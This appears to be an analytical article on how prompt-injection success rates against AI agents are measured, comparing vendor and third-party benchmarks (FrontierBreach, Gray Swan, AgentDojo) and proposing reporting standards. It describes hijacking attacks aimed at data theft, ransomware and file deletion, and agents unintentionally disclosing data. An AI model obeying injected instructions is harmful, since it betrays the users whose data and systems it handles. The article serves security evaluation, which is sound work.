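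The average is useful for comparing models or tracking progress, as long as the mix of attacks stays the same. It is a poor guide to what happens once a working attack becomes public, because attackers don't pick at random from all the attacks that have been tried. One working attack is enough to disprove a claim that a product is immune, but it can't show that the product is worse than a competitor or that most attacks on it succeed.

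LayerX's finding would be more informative if Mascellino's article reported how many times the researchers ran the attack on each product and how many versions of the page they tried. Success on all six products suggests that the technique was fairly reliable, since at a 5% success rate LayerX would have needed about 20 tries per product on average. But a technique that works on the first try is more concerning than one that needs 20, and a reader can't tell which this was.

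Researchers also need to count successful attacks after a fix, because a vendor can block one malicious web page by recognising its text while a slightly different page may still work. To test a patch properly, they have to run the original attack and several variants on both the unpatched and patched versions. If LayerX and Anthropic both published such results, readers could judge whether the fix had failed.

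### FrontierBreach and the commercial testers

Security companies also publish rates, which deserve the same scrutiny as the vendors' own. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the AI security company PromptArmor, takes tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional work, and adds attacks based on ones the company's researchers have found in real products. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware.

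By late 2026 the leaderboard had 22 models, from Gemini 4 Carbon at 2.4% to Grok 4.5 at 91.4%. Gemini 4 Argon was second, at 4.3%. Three of the other models also have results on the 2026 versions of Gray Swan's benchmark that included the spring attacks:

| Model | FrontierBreach, with 95% margin | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | 4.8% |
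| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% ± 6.7 | 27.0% |

Sol was much easier to hijack than Astra or Opus 5 on both benchmarks. Astra did better than Opus 5 on FrontierBreach, but their margins of error overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance. Opus 5 did better on Gray Swan's benchmark, even though it was tested without its injection safeguards and Astra had some safeguards on. These results don't establish which of the two a company should prefer for long office tasks, which Gray Swan's single-turn scenarios don't cover.

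PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, a setting that limits how much the model reasons. But each company defines its own effort settings, so "medium" may not mean the same amount of reasoning for Claude as for Gemini. The leaderboard's label "k=5" is also ambiguous. It could mean that PromptArmor averaged five attempts or that it counted an attack as successful if any of five attempts worked. A model with an independent 10% chance of failing on each attempt would score 10% on the first reading and 41% on the second.

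The margins of error cover only chance variation within this set of tasks, not the choice of attacks, and PromptArmor chose attacks that work. It advertises the highest success rates on leading models from every provider and calls FrontierBreach the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so high success rates are good publicity for it.

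The benchmark is still defensible. PromptArmor argues that existing tests use simplified scenarios and outdated attacks that no longer work on the best models, and vendors' decisions partly support this. OpenAI retired its connectors test, and Anthropic stopped reporting ART, an older Gray Swan benchmark, because Claude models had been at or near the top score for several releases. But a test that uses only attacks selected for their success can't show how often a typical attack works, so the 2.4% and the 91.4% are best used to compare models with each other.

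### What vendors and researchers say about each other's tests

Vendors most often complain that outside tests use unrealistic conditions. OpenAI rejected the University of Washington's report on Atlas because it lacked a full end-to-end injection attack. Anthropic argues that real attackers rarely get the practice and the 200 attempts per scenario that Gray Swan's automated attacker gets.

This is a good reason not to treat that attacker's success rate as the risk to an ordinary user, but it is a weak reason to ignore a flaw. An attacker can install the same browser as the victim and practise on it for weeks before sending them anything, so the vendor may never notice the 200 attempts.

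Vendors can also object that an outside result describes a version they have already fixed. By the time readers heard about LayerX's attack, OpenAI had dealt with it in Atlas. The objection is correct, but researchers are expected to give vendors time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Stating the version tested and the date of the test solves most of the problem.

Researchers object that vendors pick the attacks, the configuration and the results they publish. Outsiders can't check figures such as the 31.5%, because only Anthropic can switch off the probes in Claude Cowork. Anthropic also paid for the July comparison in which Claude Code did far better than Codex.

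The complaint is fair, though vendors sometimes publish results that make them look bad. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 had done worse than Opus 4.7 in coding. It also publishes the 90.93% that Gray Swan's stronger attacker achieved against Opus 5. It ran a week-long bounty for outside attackers on Opus 4.8, but the equivalent for Opus 5 wasn't ready when that model's card came out.

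Publication habits also widen the gap between researchers' and vendors' numbers. A researcher who spends a month attacking a browser and fails has little to publish, so independent papers mostly report successful attacks. Vendors' announcements tend to lead with the configuration that performed best. Even when both report their results honestly, the papers can make attacks seem more reliable than they are, and the announcements can make products seem safer.

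Vendors could narrow this gap without giving outsiders access to their internal systems. When a researcher reports an attack, the vendor could rerun it a hundred times on the reported version, with safeguards on and off, and publish the success rates alongside the researcher's account. It could do the same after the fix. These runs would add little to the thousands of attempts that vendors already run for each new model.

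### From a product's figure to an application built on the API

The 0.5% figure for Opus 4.8 applied to Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork. According to VentureBeat, developers who used the same model through the API did not get those products' safeguards. A company that built its own email agent on Opus 4.8 and quoted 0.5% to customers would have claimed protection it didn't have.

The 31.5% wouldn't have been right for that company either, because Anthropic measured it in a browser, using Cowork's harness with the safeguards off. An email agent has different tools, a different system prompt and different content to read. If it can only read messages and write summaries, an injection can't make it forward anything, even if the model is easily fooled. But a badly designed harness can make an agent much more vulnerable, as OpenClaw's handling of group chats did in LivePI.

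A developer could try to rebuild the missing safeguards, but how much a safeguard helps depends on the model it protects. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplace applications with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the agent when to ask the user for approval. The tests used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions to provoke mistakes, not prompt injections. The policy cut the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra unintentionally disclosed data slightly more often with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%), though the difference is probably noise.

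OpenAI describes the policy as the default for users. A developer who writes their own prompt may leave it out. With Sol, leaving it out would have more than doubled the rate of unintended outcomes.

VentureBeat sensibly recommends that buyers get written confirmation of which figure applies to their integration and run their own injection test before an agent goes live. A vendor's rate without safeguards, measured on the surface closest to the developer's own, is still useful for deciding which models to test, but it shouldn't replace the test.

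### What a report has to state

A reader can compare two attack success rates only if both reports give the following information. The examples show how much each item can matter.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and date of the model, product and benchmark | Opus 5 scored 2.0% on Gray Swan's July benchmark and 4.8% on the September one |
| Surface | Opus 4.8's rate was 7.03% in coding and 31.5% in the browser |
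| Safeguards, on and off | Opus 4.8's browser rate fell from 31.5% to 0.5% |
| Model that answered | Opus 4.8 answered 57% of Opus 5's coding requests in September |
| Source of the attacks | GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13% |
| Number of attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in July was 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 |
| Unit of counting | Attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser succeeded in 31.5% of attempts and 63% of scenarios |
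| Rule for success | Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from about 16% to 8.5% when an attack also had to stay hidden from the user |
| Treatment of confirmations | LivePI's 0% counted every pause for approval as a blocked attack |

Researchers and vendors should report settings such as thinking and effort with the model version, since correcting the thinking setting alone raised Opus 5's computer-use rate ninefold. When they describe the source of the attacks, they should include whether the attacker practised on the test scenarios. They should also give the numbers of successes and scenarios behind each percentage, so that readers can work out how uncertain it is.

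The US government has published advice on part of this problem. CAISI's January 2025 post on agent hijacking, last updated in December 2025, recommends that evaluators keep improving shared benchmarks, adapt their attacks to the system they are testing, look at results for each malicious task, and try attacks more than once.

CAISI's experiment shows why the source of the attacks has to be on the list. On AgentDojo, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's staff worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop new attacks for that model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. They wrote the attacks using one set of user tasks and measured them on another, unlike Gray Swan's automated attacker, which practised on the test itself.

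CAISI also fixed bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and added new malicious tasks. These changes improved the benchmark, but "tested on AgentDojo" can now refer to different tests. Meta's 17.6% and CAISI's 11% are both AgentDojo results, but they come from tests too different to compare.

Reporting each malicious task separately, as recommended, would also show how much harm a successful attack could do, which the table leaves out. CAISI's five tasks ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to stealing a user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate across the tasks was 57%. A developer would care far more about the ransom than the email, and two products with the same average could differ greatly on the more harmful tasks.

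CAISI's advice barely covers finished products, because its staff tested a model in a simulated environment and didn't have to consider fallback models, confirmation steps or switching safeguards on and off. CAISI has since worked with the UK institute and several developers to create Gray Swan's injection benchmark, which gives the companies a shared set of attacks. The benchmark covers tool use, coding and computer use at the model level, but no equivalent exists for products.

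Anthropic's report on its September browser test meets nearly every item on the list, and even gives the number of successful attacks on Fable 5.1 that went through a fallback model. But it omits how the test treated requests for the user's approval, so readers can't tell whether the 0% result with auto mode depends on a user refusing them.
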